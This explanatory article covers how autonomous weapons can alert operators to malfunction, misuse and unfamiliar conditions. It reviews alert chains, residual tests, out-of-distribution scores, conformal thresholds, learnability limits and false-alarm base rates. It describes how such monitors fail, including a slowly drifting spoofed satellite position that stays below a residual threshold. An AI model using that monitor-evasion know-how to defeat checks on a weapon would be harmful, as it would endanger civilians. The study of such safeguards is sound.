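# How Autonomous Weapons Can Warn Their Operators of Malfunction, Misuse and Unfamiliar Conditions

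## What alerts from autonomous weapons are meant to catch

An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Some of these weapons are simple, such as a naval mine that explodes when a ship touches it, while others use cameras, radar and software to search an area for targets. Because no person approves each strike, people can prevent a wrong one only if they learn of the problem before the weapon fires and can still stop it. An alert is a message telling a person that a test inside or alongside the weapon has found a problem. The message may only give information, or it may include a request for a decision.

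### Weapon, operator and operating envelope

An autonomous weapon applies force when its sensors register heat, movement, shape, speed or other signals that match a "target profile", according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law protecting people in war. A target profile is a generalised description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The user therefore does not know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC's definition does not require artificial intelligence (AI). It includes mines and the automatic guns that shoot down missiles close to a ship, but not drones that only navigate by themselves or missiles that lock on to a target chosen by a person.

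The US government uses nearly the same definition. Its 2023 policy revision, as Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, dropped the word "human" before "operator" but defined an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", so the change made little difference. Here, "operator" means the person who activates or supervises the weapon and may be able to stop it. Whether they can depends on the weapon, the radio link and how many seconds there are to act.

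In 2017, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted 49 existing systems that met the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019). Almost all of them attacked objects such as incoming missiles, worked in places with few civilians and had a human supervisor in real time. Most could not move about, and militaries switched on the autonomous mode only for limited periods.

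These limits make up a weapon's operating envelope: the targets, places, times, weather, sensor quality and tasks for which engineers designed and tested the weapon and officials approved it. The US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls for confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. Under the policy, a weapon that cannot do so should end the engagement or get further input from the operator.

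A hypothetical munition circles over an area, searches for military vehicles with a camera and dives on any it finds. Its makers trained the recognition software on summer images, and testers flew the munition over green fields. In January, a unit launches it over snow. The snow reflects more light, drifts hide wheels and tracks, and a dark farm trailer stands out as sharply as a tank did against grass. The makers built the software only to produce answers, so it still produces one for every image.

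### Malfunction, misuse and unfamiliar conditions

A malfunction is a failure of hardware or software to do what it was designed to do, such as when the munition's focusing motor jams and blurs every image. Misuse means that an unauthorised person uses the weapon, or that an authorised person uses it outside its approved or lawful purpose. For example, a thief might launch a stolen munition, or a trained operator might send it over a town full of civilian vans. The problem in the snow case is an out-of-distribution input, meaning sensor data unlike the data on which the system was trained and tested. This is neither malfunction nor misuse, as every part works as designed and the unit may have acted in good faith.

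A weapon in perfect order can thus be dangerous, and a distinction the ICRC drew in 2019 between reliability and predictability explains how. Reliability is a measure of how often a system fails, while predictability concerns what it will do in a particular circumstance and with what result. A munition that homes on radar may be very reliable, detecting the right signal every time and attacking nothing else, but its user still cannot tell which radar it will hit or whether civilians are nearby. A self-test that checks motors, memory and battery addresses only reliability, so it would report no fault over the snow.

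Real incidents will often fall into more than one of these categories. If a heating element fails and frost covers the lens, the software receives images unlike any in its training set, so a malfunction has produced an out-of-distribution input. An officer who knows that the approval covers only summer and launches anyway adds misuse to unfamiliar conditions. The list of causes in the 2012 version of the US government's policy is also mixed. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it includes human error, coding errors, lost communications, jamming, decoys, cyber attacks and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". Enemy interference doesn't fit neatly into any of the three categories, because an enemy can feed the munition a false position without breaking it or using it in the ordinary sense.

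The distinction between malfunction, misuse and unfamiliar conditions matters because each requires a different measurement and sometimes a different recipient for the alert. A current sensor can detect a jammed motor, and a comparison with the training images might detect snow that those images didn't include. Neither would detect an operator deliberately aiming the munition at a town. Alerting that operator would be useless because he already knows, so the system has to warn someone else or lock the weapon.

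### The steps of an alert

Between the snow and a cancelled attack lie eight steps.

| Step | Over the snow | One way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Software computes a number from each image, such as its distance from the training images | The chosen number hardly differs between grass and snow |
| Detector | A test compares the number with values from the summer flights | The only tests on board concern temperature and battery |
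| Threshold | The number passes a limit that the engineers set | The engineers set the limit high to avoid false alarms |
| Message | The munition transmits a warning about unfamiliar ground | Jamming blocks the radio |
| Human understanding | The operator realises that vehicle recognition may now be wrong | The operator takes the warning for a weather notice |
| Decision | The operator chooses to call off the attack | The operator trusts the weapon and lets it continue |
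| Command | The operator sends an abort order | The control unit offers no abort once the dive has begun |
| Effect | The munition turns away or disarms | The order arrives after impact |

The chain works only if all eight steps succeed. If each step works 95 per cent of the time and failures are independent, the whole chain works about 66 per cent of the time (0.95 to the eighth power). Improving the detector from 95 to 99 per cent raises that only to about 69 per cent. Independence is also a simplification, because one cause can make several steps fail together. For example, jamming that blocks the warning will probably block the abort order as well.

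An alert system can miss a real problem or raise a false alarm when nothing is wrong. With a given measurement, engineers who lower the alert threshold to reduce misses will get more false alarms, and an operator who has dismissed twenty false alarms may dismiss the next warning too.

Good measurement achieves little when the later steps are missing, as a road accident in San Francisco in late 2023 shows. A human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car from the company Cruise. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) reports that the Cruise car's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds ahead. The car sped up instead of sounding its horn or slowing down. It braked hard only later and hit her. Its accelerometers registered the impact, but the car then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her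 about 20 feet.

### Data problems and "known unknowns"

*Known Unknowns* (Holland Michel, 2021), published by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), explains why autonomous weapons will meet conditions that nobody tested. An autonomous system needs data that are complete, relevant, accurate and aligned with the data used in its development and testing. Such data are hard to get in war, where conditions are harsh and change quickly, and where an opponent is trying to make them worse. A system may therefore perform less well in use than it did in trials, and some of its failures will be both inevitable and impossible to anticipate. The report calls these failures "known unknowns" because people know that failures will happen but not which ones.

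*UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand, 2021) lists the four most common data problems, and the circling munition could encounter all of them. Low cloud could hide half of a convoy, leaving the data incomplete. Vibration could smear the image, lowering the quality of the data. An enemy could supply false data by setting out inflatable tanks or broadcasting a false satellite position. Snow could make the data in deployment differ from the data used in development. Only this last problem involves unfamiliar data by definition. No single detector covers all four. One that measures unfamiliarity, for example, would miss a good decoy, which is dangerous because it resembles the training images.

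In October 2020 an executive of a military sensor company presented a targeting algorithm as able to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, the algorithm marked a tree and a man walking through a car park as identical targets in the demonstration video. An error that shows up in a demonstration is less worrying than one that stays hidden, because soldiers can learn to watch for it. The article contrasts the video error with an infrared sensor that mistakes a cluster of hot radiators for a group of people. If no test included radiators, soldiers would have no reason to doubt the weapon until after it had fired.

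In a UNIDIR press release (2021), Holland Michel called the failure modes of autonomous systems "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". The claim rests on how such systems use data and on examples, not on a count of weapon failures, which would require figures that militaries seldom publish. The closest available figures are for self-driving cars. Cummings sorted crashes reported in 2023 into four groups: possible false detections, in which the car brakes for an obstacle that is not there (50 per cent), mistakes after unexpected actions by others (33 per cent), missed detections (10 per cent) and planning errors (7 per cent). Designers had anticipated only the last two groups, so 83 per cent of the crashes were of kinds that became apparent only on the road. Cars are not weapons, and nobody knows for certain why many of those cars braked. But the cars had no enemy trying to deceive them, so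 weapons seem unlikely to do better.

Some unfamiliar conditions are foreseeable. Designers can expect winter, but they cannot predict which shape in the snow the software will classify as a tank. For foreseeable conditions, the system should check the date, position, air temperature and hours since launch against the approved limits. For the rest, engineers need a test that reacts to unfamiliar data without a list of what might go wrong, which they call out-of-distribution detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews this method as one part of demonstrating that a system is safe, and gives several caveats for engineers who build it in.

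Where the test runs also matters. In a self-report, the system assesses its own reliability, so whatever causes errors in the recognition software may also cause errors in the report. An independent monitor is a separate component that checks the weapon's behaviour from outside, using its own logic and, if possible, its own sensors. A thermometer that blocks a summer-only munition below freezing is a crude independent monitor, but it does not depend on how the camera software interprets snow.

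### Whether anyone can act on the alert

In 2019, the ICRC set out what an operator supervising an autonomous weapon needs in order to intervene. The operator must have situational awareness, meaning a continuous and correct understanding of what the weapon is doing and where. The operator also needs enough time to override or deactivate the weapon and a means of doing so, either physical controls within reach or, for a distant weapon, a permanent communication link.

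An alert about conditions can come much earlier than an alert about a target. Suppose that the munition takes 20 seconds from selecting a vehicle to hitting it, and that the detector reacts only once a vehicle is in view. The detector needs 3 seconds of images, the warning takes 1 second to arrive, the operator needs 12 seconds to look and decide, the order takes 1 second to return, and the munition needs 2 seconds to turn away. That makes 19 seconds, which leaves one to spare. If the detector reacts to the snow itself, before any vehicle appears, the operator may have minutes.

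The ICRC also suggested a stricter safeguard, in which the weapon would always alert a person before beginning an attack and leave enough time for them to intervene or authorise it. This would not depend on a detector noticing anything unusual, but the operator would have to judge every attack, and a weapon that waits for authorisation each time is no longer autonomous in the sense defined above. The ICRC also warned that supervision has limits, because people place too much trust in machines and lose track of what they are doing.

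Which of these remedies are available depends on the communication link. With a constant link, the operator can watch the camera image, receive the alert and answer it. If hills, distance or jamming interrupt the link, the alert may arrive late or without the image that would explain it, and engineers must decide in advance what the munition does while it waits. With no link, the detector cannot alert anyone. It can only trigger a default action, which the weapon takes when no answer comes and which may be to continue, abort or disable itself.

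An early example of a default action dates from 1907, when states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once their users lost control of them. The ICRC now argues similarly that autonomous weapons that a user cannot monitor and deactivate in time should have an effective mechanism for self-destruction or self-neutralisation, with self-deactivation as a backup. A timer alone could satisfy part of that, but it would not stop a munition that misreads snow in its first minute. That requires a fail-safe triggered by a detector, and the ICRC noted in 2019 that designers can make a system deactivate when it malfunctions or meets an unknown environment. Stopping can create new dangers, as when a self-driving car halts on a fast motorway or a defensive gun shuts itself down and leaves a ship exposed to an incoming missile. A circling munition can stop more safely, provided that it can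 disarm and come down away from people.

### Rules and neural networks

The munition in the snow relies on a neural network, software that learns patterns from large numbers of examples. But in February 2026 Cummings wrote, without giving a count, that the vast majority of AI in weapons was still rule-based, meaning that programmers write out the conditions under which the system acts. The ICRC had made the same observation about autonomous weapons in 2019. Cummings also described significant efforts to bring neural networks into weapons.

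Experiments on neural networks apply to only some of today's weapons, though probably to a growing share. A rule-based weapon has no training images to compare new data with. Its engineers can often write down the conditions it was designed for as limits on speed, size, frequency or position, and check each one directly. It can still break, fall into the wrong hands or meet a situation that its programmers never considered. For example, a rule to attack a particular radar signal works exactly as written even when the radar stands beside a hospital. Nobody can fully write down the conditions that an image-classifying network was trained for, because they are implicit in thousands of training pictures. Engineers have to estimate from the data whether a new image falls within those conditions.

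## Theory of detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its limits

Checking for hardware faults is almost as easy as checking written limits, because engineers know how a working part behaves. Unfamiliar images are much harder to detect. Several scores estimate how closely a new image resembles a neural network's training images, but each is known to fail in some cases. Theorists have also proved that in some settings no method can succeed.

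### Faults and missing data

A built-in test compares a part with its specification. Before launch and at intervals in flight, the circling munition's computer can measure the battery voltage, order the focusing motor to move and confirm that it did. It can also recompute a checksum, a number calculated from the stored software that changes if the software does. Such tests catch a jammed motor or corrupted memory, but they miss a sensor that works electrically but reports the wrong value.

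Comparing redundant sensors catches some of those errors. If two thermometers differ by 15 degrees, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. With three, the computer can use the two readings that match. The method fails when one cause affects every sensor in the same way, as when frost on the lenses of three cameras blurs all their images alike.

Checks for completeness and freshness detect missing or late data. Each image carries a serial number and a time, so the computer can detect a gap or a delay. If a camera freezes and keeps sending its last good picture, say of a green summer field, that picture will pass any comparison with the training images, and only the time check will reveal the fault.

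Faults other than frost on a lens can also produce unfamiliar data. Hodge and colleagues give two examples: a worn mounting that lets a camera vibrate, and a temperature module that works in Celsius inside a system that expects Fahrenheit. A built-in test would not detect the unit mismatch, because each part does what its own designers intended.

### The residual test

A moving weapon can also compare each measurement with a prediction. The difference between them is the residual. Suppose that the munition's motion sensors predict its position one second ahead with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 3 metres in each direction, and that its satellite receiver has a typical error of 4 metres. Independent errors combine as squares, so the two positions should differ by about √(3² + 4²) = 5 metres in each direction. The test squares each difference after dividing it by the expected error,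 then adds the results:

d² = (north difference ÷ 5)² + (east difference ÷ 5)²

If nothing is wrong and the errors follow a bell curve, d² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each direction. It then exceeds 9.21 1 per cent of the time, so engineers might set the threshold there. A difference of 12 metres north and 9 metres east gives 5.76 + 3.24 = 9.00, just below the threshold. If the northward difference is 16 metres instead, d² is 13.48, which triggers an alert. Working equipment would produce a value that high about once in 850 checks.

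When errors in different directions depend on each other, the general form is d² = rᵀS⁻¹r. Here r is the list of differences and S is the covariance matrix, a table of how large the errors are expected to be and how they vary together. The result is reliable only if S is accurate. If the engineers had assumed a typical error of 10 metres instead of 5, the larger difference above would have scored 3.37 and passed.

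Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger errors go undetected. At one check a second, a 1 per cent false-alarm rate means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average. To reduce the rate to one in a million checks, engineers must raise the threshold to 27.6, and a position error of less than about 26 metres will then usually go undetected.

A patient enemy can stay below either threshold by broadcasting a false satellite position that drifts slowly, for example by 1 metre a second. Navigation software normally blends each measurement into its own estimate, and with the errors above it would move the estimate 36 per cent of the way towards each measurement (9 ÷ 25). The residual then settles at about 2.8 metres, which gives a d² of only 0.3. After five minutes the munition is almost 300 metres from its estimated position, and the test has not detected the error. Comparing the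 estimate with something the enemy does not control, such as a terrain map, could reveal the drift.

### Scores for unfamiliar images

No simple formula predicts what the next image should look like. An input can also be unfamiliar to the network even when the system is inside its operating envelope. Hodge and colleagues point out that the conditions a system's designers specify differ from those its network has learned. A rare European traffic sign, for example, may fall within a car's specification but be almost absent from its training images. Engineers therefore look for signs of unfamiliarity inside the network.

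Suppose that the munition's network sorts images into tank, lorry and empty ground. It first converts an image into a list of perhaps several hundred numbers, called features, that summarise what is in it. From the features it computes one number for each class, called a logit, with a higher logit for a better match. The softmax function turns the logits f into probabilities that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(fₖ) ÷ Σᵢ exp(fᵢ)

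**Maximum softmax probability** is the largest of these values. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, found that it tends to be lower for unfamiliar images, so a low value can trigger an alert. But it is a poor estimate of the chance that the network is right. When they fed random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, its maximum softmax probability averaged 91 per cent. This happens partly because the exponential function in softmax turns a modest lead in the logits into a much larger lead in probability.

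**The energy score** uses the same logits without discarding their overall size. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define it as

E = −T · log Σᵢ exp(fᵢ ÷ T)

where T is a constant that can simply be 1. Training pushes the energy of familiar images down, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one. Say that a tank on grass produces logits of 8, 4 and 2, and a farm trailer in snow produces 4, 0 and −2. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so "tank" gets 98 per cent both times. The energies are −8.02 and −4.02, and a threshold between them would catch the trailer. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind, in which a familiar photograph and a foreign one had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

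**Mahalanobis distance** works on the features instead of the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of all training images in each class to get a class centre μ. They also compute one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features spread around those centres. For a new image with features h, the squared distance to a class is

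(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

and the score takes the nearest class. This is the residual test again, with a class centre in place of a predicted position. Scaling by the usual spread matters. If one feature normally varies by 1 unit and another by 4, an image that is 4 units off in both has a squared distance of 16 + 1 = 17, almost all of it from the feature that seldom changes. Lee and colleagues also combine distances from several layers of the network, since the early layers keep details of an image that the final one may have dropped.

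**Ensemble disagreement** requires several networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) trains the same design from different random starting points, with five networks as the suggested default, and averages their probabilities. The networks should agree where the training data determined the answer and may differ elsewhere. Suppose five networks all give "tank" a probability of 0.6 for one image, but give 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 for another. The average is 0.6 for both images, but the networks disagree about the second.

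There are several ways to measure the members' disagreement. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), a study of telescope detections, uses the standard deviation of their probabilities, which is 0 for the first image and 0.37 for the second. Another measure is mutual information, which is the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. With two classes, it is 0 for the first image and about 0.45 bits for the second.

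Running five networks takes roughly five times the computing power of running one, which a small munition may not have. The doctoral thesis *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explores a method that needs less computing power, which is to slightly alter the parameters of a single network many times and check whether its answers conflict. The thesis also argues that larger models and datasets reduce overconfidence but do not remove its cause.

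### Setting the threshold

Any such score needs a threshold above which an image counts as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues choose the threshold from familiar data alone, so that a large share of those images pass. For the munition, engineers could take 1,000 summer images that were not used in training, sort them by score and place the threshold so that 950 pass. That sets the false-alarm rate at about 5 per cent in similar conditions. The miss rate remains unknown, and the threshold might catch nearly all snow scenes or nearly none, because no snow images were used to set it.

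Conformal prediction turns this procedure into a guarantee. Take n calibration images with known scores, where a higher score means less familiar. For a new image, count how many calibration images score at least as high, then compute

p = (count + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

and raise an alert when p is 0.05 or less. With 999 calibration images, the alert comes when the new score is among the top 50 of the 1,000. If the new image comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This holds for any score and any network, however bad, and it needs no bell curve.

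The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration images and the new image are equally likely to appear in any order. Video from a single flight violates this assumption because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and a thousand of them may hold little more information than a few dozen separate scenes. The guarantee also applies only to the average false-alarm rate across all conditions. If four-fifths of the images show open fields, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, and one-fifth show woodland, with a rate of 21 per cent, the average is 5 per cent. A unit fighting in woodland would then get false alarms at about four times the average rate.

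Another version of conformal prediction returns a set of labels, such as "tank or lorry", that contains the right one at least 95 per cent of the time. This guarantee also depends on exchangeability, so it does not hold over snow, where the operator needs it most. The alert version is safer in this respect because its guarantee covers only false alarms in familiar conditions, but it does not guarantee that snow will trigger an alert.

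### High confidence far from the training data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks, a very common type of neural network, become more confident as images become stranger. A ReLU network is built from units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. These units divide the space of all inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the logits change linearly with the input.

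When an input is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually stays in one region, where the logits grow steadily at different rates. If two logits are 2α and 1.5α, the gap between them is 0.5α. The softmax confidence is then 62 per cent when α is 1, 99.3 per cent when α is 10 and 99.995 per cent when α is 20. By the theorem, the confidence approaches 100 per cent for almost every starting direction, under a mild condition that a normally trained network should meet. Rescaling the softmax with a temperature constant does not prevent this. The energy score would do even worse in this example, because the rising logits lower the energy and make the input look more familiar.

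Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because it needs inputs that can grow without limit and a pixel's brightness has a maximum. Where a sensor can report very large values, a simple range check would catch the extreme cases. Hein and colleagues also prove that another design, the radial basis function network, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from its training data. They trained ordinary networks to give low-confidence answers on random noise and on the most misleading variations of that noise, which lowered confidence on several kinds of unrelated images as well. For the munition, the theorem mainly means that engineers cannot assume a sufficiently strange scene will produce a low-confidence answer.

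### Models that rate foreign images as more likely

Another approach ignores the class labels and learns how probable each image is. A generative model estimates a probability density p(x) for every possible image x, and engineers could then reject images with a low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, using a model trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model assigned far higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which were absent from its training data, than to new photographs of animals and vehicles. The house numbers scored 2.39 bits per dimension and the animals and vehicles scored 3.46, where a lower number means a more likely image. Two other types of generative model had the same problem, although a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher densities to animals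 and vehicles.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the average and spread of the pixel values in the two sets. In a simple case, each image consists of 3,072 independent numbers, each following a bell curve around zero. The most likely image is a flat grey square, where every number is zero. But thousands of small deviations add up, so a typical image lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 units away from the grey square, and practically no real image comes near it. A test that rejects only unlikely images would still accept the grey square. By the same reasoning, a smooth snowfield could score as more likely than the grass in the training set.

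One response is to reject images whose density is either unusually high or unusually low. Another is to compare densities from two models. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a 2019 likelihood-ratio method that divides the density from the main model by the density from a second model, which captures only general background. Smoothness affects both densities equally, so it cancels out. This method separated familiar from unfamiliar data better than density alone.

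*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains why density alone is not enough. The chance that x is foreign depends on the ratio p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x), and the numerator is unknown. In the paper's example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2. An accurate model of the familiar data rates −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, though nearly all foreign values are above 0. Given one familiar and one foreign value, it rates the foreign one as more suspicious about 86 per cent of the time. A badly wrong model centred far to the left does so 92 per cent of the time, because it assigns lower density to values further right. A more accurate model of familiar data can therefore make a worse detector, but engineers could exploit this only if they knew where the foreign data would lie.

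### When detection cannot be learned

Improving the score may not be enough. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that, with no restrictions on what the familiar and foreign data look like, no algorithm that trains only on familiar data can approach the best possible error rate as the data grow.

Their argument depends on overlap between images inside and outside the munition's envelope. Suppose a dark rectangle appears in 10 per cent of inside images and 40 per cent of outside ones. Whether the detector should flag dark rectangles then depends on what share of all images come from outside. If the share is 1 per cent, flagging them produces errors on 9.9 per cent of all images, while accepting them produces errors on only 0.4 per cent. If it is half, flagging produces errors on 5 per cent and accepting on 20 per cent. When both kinds of error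 count equally, flagging becomes the better choice once the outside share passes 20 per cent. The training data contain no outside images, so that share cannot be estimated from them, however many summer photographs they include.

Fang and colleagues also proved a second impossibility, for familiar and foreign data that never overlap. Any finite training set leaves gaps between its images and provides no evidence about whether those gaps contain familiar or foreign scenes. For standard fully connected networks, they found detection learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet that condition, but there are so many possible images that this offers little practical reassurance. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reports similar results for a measure that ignores the outside share and considers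 only how well a score ranks familiar images above foreign ones.

The same two papers also show when detection can be learned. In one realistic case, where the number of familiar datasets is limited, it can be learned if and only if a single rule can perform nearly as well as possible both on the familiar data and against every foreign source. The theory also supports detection where foreign images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect a single algorithm to work everywhere.

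Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They require only that an algorithm eventually succeeds, even if nobody can say beforehand how many images it will need. Their results depend on what engineers may assume about the data.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? | Can engineers know the number of images in advance? |
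|---|---|---|
| Familiar and foreign data never overlap | Not in general | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates them | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data lie within a known range |
| They never overlap, and the density of one of them changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the familiar data lie within a known range |
| They never overlap, and everything between two familiar points is also familiar | Not with two or more measurements | No |
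| The same, and the familiar data also have a density | Yes | No, even within a known range |

In the gap case, foreign images always differ from familiar ones by more than a known distance, so the detector can accept every image within that distance of a training image and reject the rest. It will never accept a foreign image, and its false alarms will disappear as training images fill the familiar region.

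Filling that region may take an impractical number of training examples. If each measurement's range is covered in ten steps, two measurements need up to 100 examples and twenty need up to 10²⁰. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may do well on tests because real data have helpful properties such as these gaps. The assumption that such gaps exist is doubtful over a battlefield, because decoys and camouflage are meant to close them. It is much more reasonable for a few physical measurements, such as temperature, altitude and speed.

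### Whether the scores answer the right question

Li and colleagues object more broadly to every score taken from an ordinary classifier. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from aeroplanes, so it will classify an aeroplane with a few dog-like features as a dog with high confidence. Feature scores measure whether an image produces unusual features, and softmax scores measure whether the network strongly favours one of its known classes, but neither measures whether the image comes from outside the training distribution.

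To test the point for features, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of familiar and foreign images together, an advantage no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the difficult sets, so the features lacked the necessary information. Where the information was present, the features most useful for detecting one foreign set made detection of other sets worse. The networks' confidence was also an unreliable sign of familiarity. Their predictions were uncertain for familiar photographs that contained several objects, and were as confident for foreign pictures of striped textures as for familiar images.

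Several popular remedies have the same difficulty. The networks in an ensemble give more similar outputs as familiar data accumulate, so with unlimited summer images the five networks could agree completely, even about snow. Training on examples of foreign images helps against similar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It then rejected bottles and cans but did poorly with hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than cups. In another experiment, training a network to report low confidence on foreign images cut its accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered but still recognisable pictures. For the munition, that would mean more alerts but poorer recognition in light rain.

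Li and colleagues accept that prior training on a wide range of classes generally improves detection. Their argument is weaker against detectors with a narrow purpose. If engineers know that winter is the main danger, they can collect snow images and train a snow detector, which tests directly for the condition they care about. Detecting unfamiliar scenes that nobody thought to include in the training remains an unsolved problem.

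Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, question whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is the right goal, since an operator needs to know when the network is wrong and unfamiliarity is only a proxy for that. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps. At the second step the network's accuracy had fallen from about 94 to 80 per cent, so a monitor that rejected all of those images as unfamiliar would have discarded four correct answers for every mistake. More dangerously, a network can misread an image that closely resembles its training data, and even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would not flag the mistake.

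*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* describes a fatal crash in which a car's software mistook the white side of a truck for bright sky. Trucks and bright skies are both common on roads, so a test for unfamiliarity might well have raised no alert. Guérin and colleagues therefore want developers to judge monitors by how many of the network's wrong answers they stop. This measure is also better for weapons, but it requires images with known correct answers, which are scarce for battlefield conditions. A commander may also have good reason to want an alert about snow even while the network is still right, because the weapon's approval does not cover snow.

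### Rare events and false alarms

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. Take 10,000 images, of which 1 in 100 lies outside the envelope, and a detector that catches 95 per cent of those with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It flags 95 of the 100 outside images and 495 of the 9,900 inside ones. Only 95 of the 590 alerts are true, or about 16 per cent. In general, if π is the share of outside cases, c the share of them that the detector catches and a the false-alarm rate, then

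share of alerts that are true = cπ ÷ (cπ + a(1 − π))

If foreign images are 1 in 10,000, the share of alerts that are true drops to about 0.2 per cent. Improving the catch rate to 100 per cent barely changes this. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps far more. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, about 91 per cent of the alerts in the original example would be true. Researchers most often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random foreign image as stranger than a random familiar one. Designers cannot calculate the share of true alerts from the AUROC alone, because it stays the same however rare foreign images are. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that it is not ideal when one kind of image greatly outnumbers the other.

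Speed makes the problem worse. The munition processes ten images a second, or 600 a minute, so a 5 per cent false-alarm rate produces about 30 false alarms a minute, which is more than any operator could examine.

### Waiting for repeated detections

The usual way to reduce false alarms is to send an alert only after several detections in a row. Suppose the munition waits for three, and errors on different images are independent. The chance that three given familiar images all trigger the detector is 0.05³, or about 1 in 8,000, so false alarms come about once every 14 minutes instead of 30 times a minute. Over snow, three given images all trigger it 86 per cent of the time (0.95³), and if the first run fails, another soon follows. The average wait for an alert rises from about 0.1 to 0.33 seconds. If snow is present in 1 case out of 100, a run of three correctly indicates snow about 99 per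 cent of the time.

Those figures are too optimistic, because successive images are not independent. At ten frames a second, a shadow that triggers the detector in one image is still there in the next. If each false detection has an 80 per cent chance of repeating in the following image, three in a row occur 3.2 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8), only about a third less than the 5 per cent for a single detection.

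The munition has to wait until it is looking at different ground before another check can give nearly independent evidence. If each wait takes two seconds, three checks take four seconds longer than one. In the attack timed earlier, the detector reacted only once a vehicle was in view, and the attack sequence left one second to spare. Adding four seconds would make the abort order arrive after impact. The extra checks would barely delay the order if the detector examined the ground before any vehicle appeared.

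Waiting for repeated detections suits lasting conditions, such as snow, fog or a damaged lens, but works badly for brief events. A tractor visible for two frames between trees can never produce three detections, however unfamiliar it looks. Engineers can reduce this problem by having the system alert immediately when a score is extreme and wait for repetition only when it is borderline. They then have two thresholds to set, and can again use familiar data only to estimate how often each will cause a false alarm.

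## Benchmark tests of detectors on photographs, radar and infrared images

Engineers need unfamiliar images to measure how many a detector misses, and benchmarks supply them. On photographs, the best detectors now flag as unfamiliar almost every input that looks nothing like the training data, but they miss most of the unfamiliar images in the hardest recent test. Radar tests have revealed a different problem with recognition software, which often relies on the ground around a vehicle as well as on the vehicle itself.

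### How a benchmark works

Researchers train a network on a fixed set of classes, often the 1,000 kinds of object and animal in the ImageNet photograph collection. They then give the detector new photographs from those classes, mixed with photographs of other things, and check whether its scores separate the two groups.

The AUROC measures how often an unfamiliar image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a familiar one. Suppose three familiar images have scores of 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar images have scores of 3 and 5. The unfamiliar image has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83 per cent. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and a value well below 50 means that the detector tends to rate unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones.

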